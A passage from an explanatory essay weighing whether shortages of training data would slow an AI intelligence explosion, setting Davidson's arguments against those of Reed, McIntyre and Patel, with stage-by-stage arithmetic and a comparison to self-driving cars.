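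One pattern does suggest that data matters. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can produce training tasks in large numbers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. This is what we would expect if capability grows fastest where developers can make good training tasks. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and its limit of five attempts restricts how much a model can gain from extra inference compute.

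### Davidson's case for a delay

The strongest test of growth without more compute would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster while the number of chips hardly changes. Critics say a shortage of data would prevent it. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson looks for the bottleneck in each phase of progress and concludes that data would slow progress but not stop it.

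Davidson takes the risk most seriously in the phase before the explosion, when developers are still trying to automate research. They have plenty of code to train on but little data showing good research taste, such as knowing which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Davidson accepts that this could cause a significant delay.

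Davidson expects no shortage in the *quantity* of data once AI can do the research. Better software achieves the same capability with less compute and less data, so this kind of progress doesn't require ever larger datasets. Researchers can also reuse the same text in every experiment.

*Coverage* is a bigger problem, because little has been written about new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and they train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, the next model will have only a few papers about it to learn from. AI would have to write a large and varied collection of examples, or find a way to learn from fewer. Davidson calls this extra work a "paradigm tax" and expects developers to manage it, but with slower progress.

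*Quality* has a similar problem. Filtering web pages and hiring experts both bring training data closer to the level of the best human work, which Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. Data above that ceiling can't be collected, so models would have to produce better examples than any they had seen, by thinking for longer or by solving problems they generate whose answers are easier to check than to find. Davidson thinks this will work but will be harder than copying experts. The extra difficulty may be small, since data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling without an obvious slowdown in software progress.

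The argument that a lack of human data would slow progress but not halt it relies on progress continuing to accelerate. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of data makes every stage take 50% longer, the stages take six months and a month and a half, so the second is still much shorter than the first. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

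After that, AI would still have to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Davidson expects it to learn about as efficiently as people by then, so it would need far fewer examples. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience.

Companies might refuse to share such records. In Davidson's example, three sandwich firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9, or $3 each. But if only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third could demand $4 for its data, so each firm has a reason to hold out. Davidson answers that an AI company could train a separate model for each firm and keep competitors from using it. Davidson expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

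### Does every stage pay the same price?

Davidson's conclusion depends on the handicap being about the same at every stage. For example, four stages might last eight, four, two and one months without data problems, 15 months in all. The table shows the effect of a constant handicap and of one that doubles at each stage.

| Stage | No handicap | Every stage takes 1.5 times as long | Handicap doubles: 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long |
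|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| Total | 15 months | 22.5 months | 48 months |

If the handicap doubles at each stage, progress doesn't accelerate at all. Davidson argues that no stage above the ceiling can draw on human data, so the loss is the same for each. But replacing that data could get harder, because better examples might take disproportionately more reasoning to produce, or new techniques might depart further from anything in the human record. Each generation of AI would also be better at making data and learning from it, which supports Davidson's view. No experiment has yet measured how these effects balance, because models have only recently started to pass human experts in a few fields.

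The claim about quantity also has a weakness. Davidson thinks it plausible that much of the past progress in software came from better data. If so, earlier forecasts of an intelligence explosion were too aggressive unless data keeps improving quickly.

A reader of the Forethought essay raised the more basic objection that an explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so a researcher must develop it from a few recent results. Davidson expects AI to match human researchers before then, because its speed, numbers and knowledge would make up for inefficient learning, and people would keep doing the tasks with the least data.

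### The case that recording human skill takes years

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* collects the arguments on the other side. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that much of what AI would need to learn exists only in people's heads. AI research involves designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and manufacturing the chips. People learn these skills through experience and rarely write them down.

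Reed imagines every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. Reed thinks that developers would need months of recordings to begin with, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. These delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

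Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for several leading developers. Its tasks for training models to resist malicious instructions require expert "red teamers", who attack systems to find weaknesses, and the supply of top red teamers is limited. McIntyre doubts that current training methods could make much use of raw recordings of experts at work, because the recordings are too unstructured. He warns that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in the scarcity of what his company sells, but he also sees the shortage directly. Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field.

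The critics add that synthetic data can't fill the gap, because a model that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't write realistic examples of one. This is a good argument against having a model invent the data from nothing, but it has less force once the model can try things in the real workplace and see the results. AI companies can arrange that more easily for AI research than for any other job, because they own the computers, employ the experts and can record every experiment. Reed's chip factory is therefore a better example of what could delay new hardware, or AI's spread through the economy, than of what could stop a software explosion.

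The critics' estimate that the process would take years depends on how many rounds of recording and retraining AI would need. If each round takes six months and developers need six, the process takes three years no matter how many people wear cameras. If the AI can learn from messy recordings as an apprentice does, one round might be enough. Reed and Patel base their expectations on current training methods, while Davidson assumes that AI researchers will already have found much better ones. Reed replies that automated researchers will probably be worst at inventing new approaches.

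### Learning to drive

Self-driving cars show how much data AI can need when the data has to come from the physical world. According to Transformer, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its driverless cars. The comparison is a little unfair, since a 17-year-old has already spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. But the teenager's head start also supports Davidson's hope that broad earlier learning can reduce the practice needed for a new skill.

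Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it has taken decades. Practical limits slow every round, and so does the need for safety, since a serious mistake on the road may kill someone.

Data on rare events takes longer to collect. Suppose a dangerous situation arises on average once in 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. With 3,000 cars each covering 40,000 miles a year, that would take two and a half years. Faster chips would not shorten that time, but more cars would, and simulation helps when engineers already know what to simulate.

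Davidson replies that a trained model may transfer badly to a new field while the method that trained it transfers well. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and robot control. Developers could therefore look for an efficient way of learning on digital tasks and then apply it to physical ones. These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero had a perfect simulation of each game and could play as many games as its training required. Davidson's argument requires a method that still learns from a few examples when practice is slow and mistakes can do serious damage. People can learn this way, so it is possible, but no AI system has yet done so across a wide range of physical work.

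The delay may also be shorter for other jobs than for driving. A car must handle almost every situation safely before it can drive unsupervised, whereas an AI bookkeeper can start work while a person checks the accounts, and each correction becomes training data. Surgery and running a chemical plant are more like driving. Most compute-based forecasts concern cognitive work, so they could be right about when AI masters research and still be years too early about when it can perform surgery or run a chemical plant.
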